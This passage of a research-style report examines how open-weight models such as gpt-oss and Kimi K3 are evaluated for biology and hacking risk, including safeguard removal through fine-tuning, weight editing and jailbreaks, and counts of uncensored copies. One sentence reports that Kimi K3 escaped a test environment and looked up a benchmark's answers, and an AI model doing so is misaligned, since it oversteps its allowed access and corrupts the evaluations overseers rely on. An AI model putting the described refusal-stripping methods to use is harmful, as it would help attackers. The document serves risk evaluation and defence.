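| Tacit knowledge (unwritten know-how) | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published procedures) | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Worse | Significantly better |

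On the tacit knowledge test, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert, but none beat the consensus of experts. OpenAI could therefore have reported the same scores as better or worse than expert level, depending on which human standard it chose.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that most of the gain came from removing the model's refusals and from web browsing. An attacker could probably get both for far less than a seven-figure sum, since the original gpt-oss could already use a browser. Some of the gain came from greater ability in biology. OpenAI also tried using more compute at test time, by having several copies of the model answer each question on the tacit knowledge test and taking the most common answer, but this did not raise the score.

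SecureBio tested the tuned model on four exams (HPCT, MBCT, VCT and WCB). On average the model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3–5 points better than DeepSeek-R1-0528 with browsing. That lead could easily be chance. Three of the exams had 200, 101 and 70 questions, and the fourth, HPCT, had 100 in Reflection AI's later tests. If HPCT had about 100 here too, the standard error would be up to about 2.5 points for a model's average over the four exams and up to about 3.5 for the difference between two models, or somewhat less because both answered the same questions. OpenAI adds that the browsing software SecureBio used for R1 also introduced some uncertainty.

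OpenAI had filtered hazardous documents out of gpt-oss's original training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To see how the halving had affected the model, it also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability and no such reduction. After OpenAI trained both models in the same way not to refuse requests, they also scored similarly on biology. OpenAI took this as a hint that attackers could not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

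That inference is weak. The two models differ in other ways, and halving a dataset still leaves a model plenty to learn from, since a fact that appeared a thousand times would still appear five hundred times. Removing a subject more thoroughly seems to work better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a result by O'Brien and colleagues that filtering out text on biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the subject than methods applied after the main training. OpenAI acknowledges that an attacker might gain something by restoring the hazardous documents that were filtered out.

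### Almost no change in hacking

OpenAI trained the hacking copy on 264 challenges and held back the professional-level ones for the final test. The copy did slightly better on these than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the copy scored 3 percentage points below o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. These attacks therefore couldn't show whether the training had worked, since the copy could have got twice as far as the original and still scored zero.

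The changes that had helped in biology helped little with hacking. gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests. The trained copy made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It failed mostly through general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools, abandoning promising approaches and guessing at answers. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as a general agent, and thinks this is why a little more training on hacking made so little difference.

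*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* lists other methods that OpenAI tried, such as training the model on a stronger model's successful solutions and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four points.

OpenAI then estimated how far sheer persistence could take an attacker. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so OpenAI added an exponent, α, to the usual formula for repeated attempts:

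chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

If α is 1, the tries are independent. If α were 0.5 (an invented value), 367 tries would be equivalent to only about 19 independent ones. OpenAI fitted the formula to its results and estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. OpenAI's standard tests used 16 tries, so the estimate probably extrapolates well beyond the data and could be far off. OpenAI thinks that a well-funded group could make that many tries in private, for example while searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to attack a live system unnoticed.

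### A tuned model against untuned rivals

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the tuned model did not reach High in either subject. OpenAI also argued that the marginal risk was small, because on most biology tests at least one existing open model came close to the tuned gpt-oss.

However, OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, and says that it therefore underestimated what the rivals could do at their worst. How much this matters depends on the two models' elicitation gaps:

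true lead of gpt-oss = measured lead + elicitation gap of gpt-oss − elicitation gap of the rival

Suppose the tuned gpt-oss scores 60 and an untuned rival scores 56. If an attacker could add 2 points to the first and 6 to the second, both would reach 62 and the measured lead of 4 points would disappear. Tuning only gpt-oss would then have made it look more dangerous relative to its rival than it was, so correcting for this would strengthen the claim that its marginal risk is small. The correction would weaken the claim only if an attacker could add more points to gpt-oss, even after OpenAI's training, than to the untuned rival. If an attacker could add 8 points to gpt-oss and 1 to the rival, the true lead would be 11 points.

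OpenAI makes much the same argument in its defence. It says it couldn't fine-tune every rival, but expects most differences in setup to favour gpt-oss. A rival that still scores higher is therefore probably more capable. This argument works well for the tests on which a rival matched gpt-oss or came close. It is less useful for TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss led even before the extra training. A fine-tuned rival might have caught up on that test, but nobody has checked.

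The treatment of the rival models was also less unequal than it first appears. When they refused the long questions about biological threats, OpenAI used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get answers. SecureBio gave R1 a browser, and OpenAI tested Perplexity Deep Research, a product that seems to be built on R1 with web search. R1 therefore mainly lacked extra training in biology. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking also lacked browsing, one of the two biggest sources of improvement for gpt-oss.

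The same unequal treatment weakens any reassurance about absolute risk. If fine-tuning would have raised Kimi K2's score by 10 points, gpt-oss added less danger than OpenAI measured, but only because a more dangerous model was already public.

Marginal risk also depends on the release date. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through the tests. If gpt-oss had been released a few weeks earlier, its lead over the available open-weight models would have been larger.

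Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas DeepSeek-R1 takes up 377 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter. Two models with equal biology scores could therefore pose different marginal risks, because many more people can run and fine-tune the smaller one. OpenAI lists ease of use and ease of fine-tuning among the factors it did not measure.

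### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. OpenAI says they made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11.

METR reviewed the method but did not test the model. OpenAI gave it an early draft of the study, details of the training data and transcripts from a trial of the method on o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and could recommend only what OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its public account. METR removed a reference to the early draft at OpenAI's request but says its conclusions did not change.

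OpenAI says it adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. METR's table adds up to 8, perhaps because METR counts one urgent recommendation as only partly addressed.

One of METR's urgent recommendations was to check ProtocolQA more carefully. Of four biology tests, this was the only one on which o3 had fallen short of the expert standard, so METR thought it especially important to whether OpenAI would rate a model as High. An earlier version turned out to overstate models' scores, so OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. METR had also asked for training that was closer to this test, so OpenAI added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to the training data. Without them, the attack would have been weakest at the skill where the model was furthest from expert level.

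METR also asked for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Readers can check that the tuned model generally scored below o3, but not how far o3 was from the High threshold, so they can't tell how large the tuned model's margin of safety was. By then, OpenAI was already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

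According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. It argues that these models need a different margin of safety because developers can do little to protect against misuse once the weights are public.

One recommendation that OpenAI rejected was to test a mixed strategy, in which an attacker uses a strong closed model for most of the work and turns to an open model only when the closed one refuses. OpenAI answered that closed models rarely refuse its mostly harmless test questions, so the experiment would reveal little about real attacks. OpenAI is probably right about those questions, but its answer leaves the danger of the mixed strategy unmeasured.

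OpenAI's assumptions also exclude a case that METR describes in a footnote. A biology start-up with more resources than the imagined attacker might heavily retrain gpt-oss for its own work and, without intending any harm, publish the new weights. An attacker could then download them without needing the skill or money to do the training. OpenAI's attacker is a reasonable model of a single hostile group, but the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that anyone can get may depend on the best-funded developer who shares a modified copy.

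### What outsiders can measure with less

Few outside evaluators have a training system like OpenAI's or a million dollars to spend on one test. But the biggest improvements in OpenAI's biology study came from removing refusals and adding a browser, so an outsider could probably have achieved much of the improvement for far less money.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published free software for the part about refusals. They work at FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety. The software removes a model's safeguards, either by fine-tuning or by editing the weights directly, and tests the model before and after. It combines two measurements into one score:

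effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, the multiple-choice exam. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests the model agrees to answer. The safety gap is how much the combined score rises when the safeguards are removed.

They tried this on ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, which are now old. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while the modified ones complied with up to 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, so the safeguards had lowered compliance without removing knowledge from the models. The next table uses the approximate accuracies of the smallest and largest Llama models and assumes compliance of 5% before modification and 95% after.

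| Llama 3 model | Accuracy | Score with safeguards | Score without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 55% | 3% | 52% |
| 405 billion parameters | 85% | 4% | 81% |

The two models score almost the same with safeguards but 29 points apart without them. Tests of the released versions therefore don't show how dangerous the models are or how much the danger grew from one to the next.

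The combined score exaggerates the danger of weak models. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so a program that did this and complied with 95% of requests would get a combined score of 44% without any knowledge of biology. Most of the smallest model's 52% could come from guessing. The formula also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on WMDP's harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues say that their score is too high if the model is less accurate on dangerous questions.

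Removing safeguards can also damage a model in ways that multiple-choice tests don't detect. After fine-tuning, the quality of the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 points, though their multiple-choice scores barely changed. Editing the weights directly caused almost no such loss. An evaluator who tried only the fine-tuning would have underestimated how useful a modified model could be.

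Model size is a practical limit. The software can modify models of up to about 300 billion parameters on one machine with eight high-end processors. Dombrowski and colleagues had to write separate code for a compressed copy of the 405-billion-parameter Llama. gpt-oss-120b is well within the limit, but Reflection AI's Beam, with 501 billion parameters, exceeds it, and Kimi K3 is more than five times the size of Beam.

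One advantage of cheap tests over OpenAI's study is that an evaluator can treat every model the same way. An outsider who removed refusals from gpt-oss, Kimi K2 and R1 and gave each the same browser would get a fairer estimate of marginal risk than OpenAI did by training one model intensively and not training the others.

### Tampering as a bound

Tampering tests change a model's weights or internal calculations to see what it can do. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared such tests with the usual search for clever prompts. They used 65 versions of Llama-3-8B that had been through "unlearning", training meant to erase hazardous biology knowledge. They attacked each version with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering. The table gives some versions' scores on the WMDP biology test, where random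 guessing gets 25%.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Unlearning by ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Unlearning by representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Unlearning by TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Brief fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge that representation rerouting had seemed to remove. An evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that nearly all of that knowledge was gone. TAR resisted fine-tuning better, but it badly damaged the model's ability to write fluently.

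The original model gained only one point from tampering, because it had nothing hidden to recover. The result for gpt-oss in hacking was similar. Modest fine-tuning is good at recovering what a model already knows, but a small gain from it doesn't rule out that longer or better training could teach the model more.

For 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks. UK AISI then tried a private prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. So if evaluators can privately fine-tune a closed model, the result is a cautious estimate of what users could get from it with prompts. The estimate could still be too low, since prompts did better on a few versions.

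Attackers can fine-tune an open-weight model too, and they may do it better than the evaluator did. The tampering score is therefore only a lower bound on what they could achieve, although usually a higher one than the evaluator could get from prompts.

A few well-chosen attacks might give the evaluator most of the information that trying every attack would, at least for models like the 65 that Che and colleagues tested. In their study, three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked. But all 65 models were versions of one small model, and the main test was multiple choice, so the study can't show how well tampering brings out the skills of a large agent.

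Testing a model with only a weak attack can be worse than not testing it, because the result makes the model look safe. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning harder. The defence held up under mild training, but harmful answers increased when the training was longer or more aggressive. Two earlier defences did about as badly under the strongest attacks. An evaluator who had tried only the mild training would have called the model resistant.

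Evaluators have no standard attack they could use to avoid this mistake. Casper and colleagues describe tests that are hard to compare, because results depend heavily on the training settings and researchers measure an attacker's effort in different units, such as training steps, computing or time. Some defences withstand thousands of training steps, but an attacker may be able to run that many in minutes for tens of dollars. It is also unclear how hard it would be for attackers to find suitable training data, which for biological weapons could be harder than the training itself.

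### Models released in 2026

Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release. No comparable study of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro seems to have appeared since. UK AISI and CAISI published hacking results for all three, but none for copies they had fine-tuned for hacking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for worst-case tests with malicious fine-tuning, but says researchers still don't know how to do them rigorously. Outsiders have done some work on open models built for biology. Scale AI describes BioRiskEval, which looks for dangerous knowledge in these models by fine-tuning them and inspecting their internal activity.

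Refusals probably hide less capability in some of the newer general models than they did in gpt-oss. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Removing refusals could not have raised its scores on those tasks. By contrast, Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over types of harm and turns of conversation. That figure describes the released version, and an attacker's modified copy could behave very differently.

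The larger unknown is how much specialist training would add. OpenAI's hacking result is a poor guide to current models because gpt-oss failed largely through general weaknesses as an agent. Kimi K3 has completed a 32-step attack that requires long-term planning and careful tool use, so specialist training might help it more. The high scores Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3 after training it on hacking also suggest that newer models could benefit more, though Z.ai has far more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined and may have improved the model in other ways at the same time.

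Beam's training gives a rough idea of what a seven-figure budget could buy. Reflection AI ran its reinforcement learning on about 10,500 processors for four weeks, or some 7 million processor-hours, and the model's scores showed no sign of levelling off. At an assumed $4 per processor-hour, that would cost about $28 million, so an attacker with $5 million could pay for a little under a fifth more training. The extra training would probably add little if it were spread over every subject, as Reflection AI's was, but it might add much more if it were all on hacking. An outside group could begin to test this by giving Beam and Kimi K3 the same small amount of hacking training and checking whether their scores kept rising.

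## Fine-tuned copies that appear after release

The weights that evaluators tested don't change after release, but other people keep fine-tuning them, compressing them, merging them with the weights of related models, and writing better scaffolds for the model. Some publish the results, so an attacker who can't train a model can download one that someone else has trained. METR gave the example of a well-funded start-up that might retrain gpt-oss and share the new weights.

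What an attacker can get from a release therefore depends on the date t:

best available(A, t) = the maximum of capability(M′, T, A) over all copies M′ that actor A can find or make by date t

The maximum capability across all available copies rises as better copies appear and rarely falls, because people keep and repost the old ones. A finding that a model completed an attack therefore remains valid, while a finding that it failed or refused applies only to the copies and scaffolds that existed at the time.

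For example, UK AISI and CAISI reported on July 23, 2026, that Kimi K3 could not turn any of 41 known Chrome flaws into a complete attack. On October 23, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same model with more training, which solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 on Moonshot's own hacking test.

### How many copies there are

10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted copies on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the model's refusals. The company searched for uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 12,360 repositories:

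| Kind of repository | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Models with refusals removed | 3,471 | 28% |
| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 | 66% |
| Merges with other models | 547 | 4% |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 | 1% |

Until October 2025, about 89 new models of the first kind appeared each month. The work then became much easier, and the rate rose to about 338 a month.

These numbers are rough. GPT-5 sorted the search results, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements. The count leaves out private copies and other sharing sites, and two repositories can hold the same weights. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used a different method and found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, with new ones rising from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. 10a Labs' averages imply only about 300 new repositories a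 month around that time, made up of 89 new models and their compressed copies. The March 2025 figure from Lin, Li and colleagues is almost three times as high, though both counts show rapid growth.

Lin and colleagues also found an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 180 million in total. The average is a poor guide to how often a typical copy is downloaded, because a few models get most of the downloads. The tenth most popular had 2.6 million, so the top ten account for at least 14% of the total. Downloads are even more concentrated across Hugging Face as a whole, where 249 of 714,018 models account for 80% of them, according to *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025). Downloads can also outnumber users, since one company's servers may fetch the same file many times.

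Most of the copies are much weaker than the models that government institutes test. In 10a Labs' count, 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good laptop. Kimi K3 is at least 350 times as large as any of these.

10a Labs also looked for public programs built on such models and found 1,643. It classed 411 of them as explicitly malicious, such as those designed for fraud or writing malware. The number of new programs rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Most of that growth came before the surge in new models, and 10a Labs links it to the models becoming easier to install. The number of models uploaded is therefore a poor guide to how much people use them.

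### Copies that only stop refusing

Fine-tuning that only removes a model's refusals adds no new knowledge. The resulting copy can still score far higher on a dangerous-capability test, as gpt-oss did on long questions about biological threats, but the original already had the ability when it was released. Evaluators who remove the refusals before testing can therefore account for thousands of such copies in advance, while a result based only on the released version may be out of date within days.

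Removing refusals often works only partly. 10a Labs cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj of 8,608 models modified in this way, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Removing refusals can also reduce general ability, as FAR.AI found when it fine-tuned Llama models to comply. Two thirds of the repositories that 10a Labs found contain compressed models, and compression lowers ability a little more. The typical public copy is therefore probably more willing to answer than the original but slightly less capable.

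People can also remove safeguards by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested "circuit breaking", a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous subjects. When they fine-tuned the protected models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection quickly stopped working. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could weaken the safeguards in the same way without noticing. A search for models advertised as uncensored would miss such copies, so the counts above leave out an unknown number of them.

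### How much skill further training can add

Some fine-tuned copies also become more capable. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas. Comparing the two models shows how much capability the extra training added.

Moonshot measured hacking ability with an in-house test that uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The agent gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It then has three attempts to make the program run code of the agent's choosing, with the software's usual protections switched on.

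Moonshot tested two versions of K3.1 Pro. It had removed security-related material from the training data of the version it released. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of both versions, K3, and a rival open model from DeepSeek. All four scores are multiples of 1/21 (90.5% is 19/21, for example), so the test very probably has 21 tasks. The last two columns are based on that number.

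| Model | Score | Tasks solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 | 17–55% |
| K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% | 19 | 71–97% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 | 60–92% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 | 65–95% |

Even with so few tasks, the rise from K3 to K3.1 Pro is too large to be chance. It is also much larger than the rise on Moonshot's in-house test of long coding projects, from about 56% to 61%, so someone who followed only the coding score would have had no warning of the jump in hacking.

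Most of the gain seems to have come from training that had nothing to do with security. The released version gained 48 points over K3, compared with 57 for the version trained with the security data. Maier's conclusion that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose fits the released version fairly well, but it goes a little too far because the full training included some security tasks. This result makes METR's start-up case more plausible, because a company could make a model better at hacking just by training it to write software.

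By contrast, gpt-oss's score barely changed when OpenAI trained it on hacking challenges. Moonshot started from a much stronger agent and probably used far more computing power, though it has not published how much. K3.1 Pro therefore doesn't show what a small group could achieve with the same base model.

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that open models can be more useful to attackers than closed ones, because attackers can remove their safety training and add specialist training. He still favours releasing more open models, partly because defenders outnumber attackers and have more computing power. There is strong evidence that attackers can remove safety training, but the evidence for large gains from specialist training comes mainly from companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which have far more resources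 than almost any criminal group.

K3.1 Pro's score is also weak evidence of how it would do on harder targets. K3 ran its own code in a third of the tasks on Moonshot's test but in none on ExploitBench, so Moonshot's tasks must be easier. K3.1 Pro could therefore score far below 81% on the Chrome flaws.

### Removing hazardous training data

Moonshot says it removed the security data so that its open release would not extend what freely available models can do. Removing the data appears to have lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, or two tasks out of 21. If the two versions differed only on those two tasks, both tasks would favor the same version half the time by chance alone. If the scores are treated as independent, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 30 points to a rise of about 11. The test therefore can't establish that the removal weakened the model.

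There are good reasons to expect a small effect. Moonshot filtered data only in the later stages of training, and K3 had presumably learned a lot about security before then. Hacking also overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, which Moonshot kept in the training data. Casper and colleagues list hacking as a subject where nobody knows whether filtering can remove the dangerous skill without removing the useful one.

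Filtering works better when it starts at the beginning of training and targets a subject that overlaps less with others. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8–9% of the documents. The filtered models performed much worse on hazardous biology and about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects.

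They then tried to teach the filtered models about the hazardous topics by training them on 305 million tokens of scientific text. After 10,000 steps, the models still showed substantial resistance. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had failed within a few hundred steps.

The attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, though, which would cost roughly $140 at an assumed $4 per processor-hour. An attacker could easily spend a hundred times as much, but might run out of suitable text first. A larger model would cost more to retrain, but it might also learn faster from the same text. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

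An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt, so a search tool could supply much of the missing knowledge. The researchers point out that a person could use the same tool directly, which limits how much the model adds. Adding circuit breaking to filtering stopped models from using the supplied text, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

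In one failed experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, expecting the models to know even less afterwards, but their scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit patterns in the exam, such as WMDP's guessable answers. A small gain on a biology exam after fine-tuning may therefore reflect better guessing rather than new knowledge.

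#### Evo 2 and protein models

Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA instead of text. Its developers left genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on sequences from such viruses to see whether the missing ability would come back. This was part of BioRiskEval, a set of tests that Scale AI has described. They measured how well the model predicted viral sequences and the effects of mutations, and checked whether its internal activity contained information about virulence, which would mean that some of the ability had survived the filtering.

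Casper and colleagues cite this work as evidence that filtering out a whole scientific field can create a durable safeguard, but filtering out a niche topic does not. Viruses depend on their hosts' cells and use the same genetic code, so a model trained on data about the hosts has probably learned a good deal that also applies to viruses. If that is why filtering was not a durable safeguard for Evo 2, the model resembles K3.1 Pro, which kept the programming skills that hacking relies on.

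Researchers could also measure how much computing it takes to undo the filtering, which would be more useful than reporting only whether it held or failed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, in which researchers fine-tuned filtered protein models on virus data and compared them during fine-tuning with unfiltered models of the same size.

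In the test data, 926 of the 1,461 sequences from viruses that infect humans belong to a single family, the retroviruses. A model that had relearned only that family could appear to have recovered knowledge of human viruses in general, so the researchers also repeated the fine-tuning and the test without retroviruses.

### Outside tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro available on its own services on October 23, 2026, and had published the weights by November 5, when TechNode published *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A month later, no outside group appears to have published a test of the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro or of any copy fine-tuned from it.

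Outsiders have tested other aspects of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran it on ten general benchmarks and ranked it fourth of 215 comparable models (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*). FAR.AI tested its safeguards. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or hacking attacks, but with up to 99.4% when they used a simple workaround. They published this on November 9, within days of the weights' release. An evaluator who had reported only the 0.3% would have greatly understated the help an attacker could get.

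The only evidence about K3.1 Pro's hacking ability comes from Moonshot. An outside check would be useful because Moonshot's test uses flaws that are already public, and working attacks on some of them may be online. Constantin reports that K3 escaped from a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers on the internet. If K3.1 Pro similarly looked up attacks during Moonshot's test, its score would be too high.

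Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is a claim about marginal risk, and Maier notes that outsiders can't check it because the test is private. The comparison also leaves out the main difference for an attacker, which is that developers of closed models can monitor and ban users. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash gives Moonshot a better argument, because it is an open model and solved one more task than K3.1 Pro. If the two are really about equal, K3.1 Pro adds little to what attackers could already download.

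Other measurements of open models' hacking skills don't show how K3.1 Pro performs. Irregular tested K3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the top open model on Epoch AI's hacking index, but that ranking doesn't reveal K3.1 Pro's score.

### How quickly findings expire

The thousands of copies on Hugging Face do not justify discarding a release-day result. Most of them are compressed versions of other copies, and most of the rest have only had their refusals removed. Many are based on small models that were never close to a dangerous level. If the evaluator tested the original with its refusals removed, almost none of these copies should score much higher.

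An attacker needs only one capable copy. Suppose, as an illustrative rate, that one in every 1,000 new copies is substantially better than its original at some dangerous task. At 338 new copies a month, there would be a 64% chance of at least one such copy within three months. Nobody has measured the real rate, and doing so would be far more informative than counting copies again.

So far, the large increases in capability have come from developers' own newer models, not from copies fine-tuned by hobbyists. This is easier for evaluators to manage, because they know to test again when Moonshot or Z.ai publicly releases a new model. They would have more trouble spotting a heavily retrained model that a company published quietly.

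How long a finding stays valid depends on what was measured. A refusal rate may mean little within a week, as with K3.1 Pro. A finding that a model can't carry out a certain attack may hold for a few months, or less if the model's developer keeps training it. Low scores on knowledge exams probably stay valid longer, at least for models that never saw the relevant data, but the best evidence for this comes from a cheap attack on small models. Estimates of marginal risk can become outdated even if nobody modifies the model, since they depend on which other models are available.

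### Retesting and tracking copies

Casper and colleagues propose testing modified versions of a model before release, releasing models in stages, and developing better ways to trace where copies come from and how people use them. In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own service and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming turns up.

The two stages of K3.1 Pro's release, on October 23 and November 4, were only eight working days apart. Under the European code of practice, at least 20 working days are appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators without the weights couldn't have fine-tuned the model themselves during that time, so they would have needed Moonshot's help to test a modified version.

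After release, evaluators have to find the copies. Hugging Face shows which models people have used as the base for others, and *The ATOM Report* (2026) describes a program that has recorded every public model's total downloads each day since July 2025. Hugging Face doesn't publish a history of a model's downloads, so outsiders need such records to trace how its popularity has changed. This tracking is incomplete. 10a Labs could not identify the original model for 6.3% of its entries, and copies on other sites or private machines don't appear at all.

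Of the 4,121 base models in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, 52 account for 80% of all fine-tuned copies. This concentration reduces an evaluator's workload, because following the descendants of a few dozen models would cover most of the activity.

Testing every copy would be wasteful. UK AISI's long hacking tests cost about $3,550 per model, so running them on 338 new copies a month would cost about $1.2 million, although small models are much cheaper to run. Testing only the three most worrying copies would cost under $11,000. General tests are also affordable. The 150 million tokens K3.1 Pro wrote on Artificial Analysis's ten benchmarks would cost $1,500 at the listed price, not counting the cost of the text it read.

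Choosing the three is difficult. Evaluators would do better to look for copies of the strongest models that have had substantial extra training in programming, security or biology than to go by popularity, because a dangerous copy may have very few downloads. A short, cheap test could then show which copies had improved enough to justify the full one. This would work best for copies made by people who mean no harm, like METR's start-up, because makers who want to hide the extra training can leave the description blank.

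Retesting can warn defenders and inform the developer's next release, but it can't withdraw a dangerous copy. After 10a Labs collected its data, an account that had published 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says that copies remain in circulation elsewhere. For a reliable comparison, the evaluator should rerun the original alongside the new copy, because test setups change. Otherwise, a difference like the 2.6 points between CAISI's two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 could be mistaken for the effect of fine-tuning.
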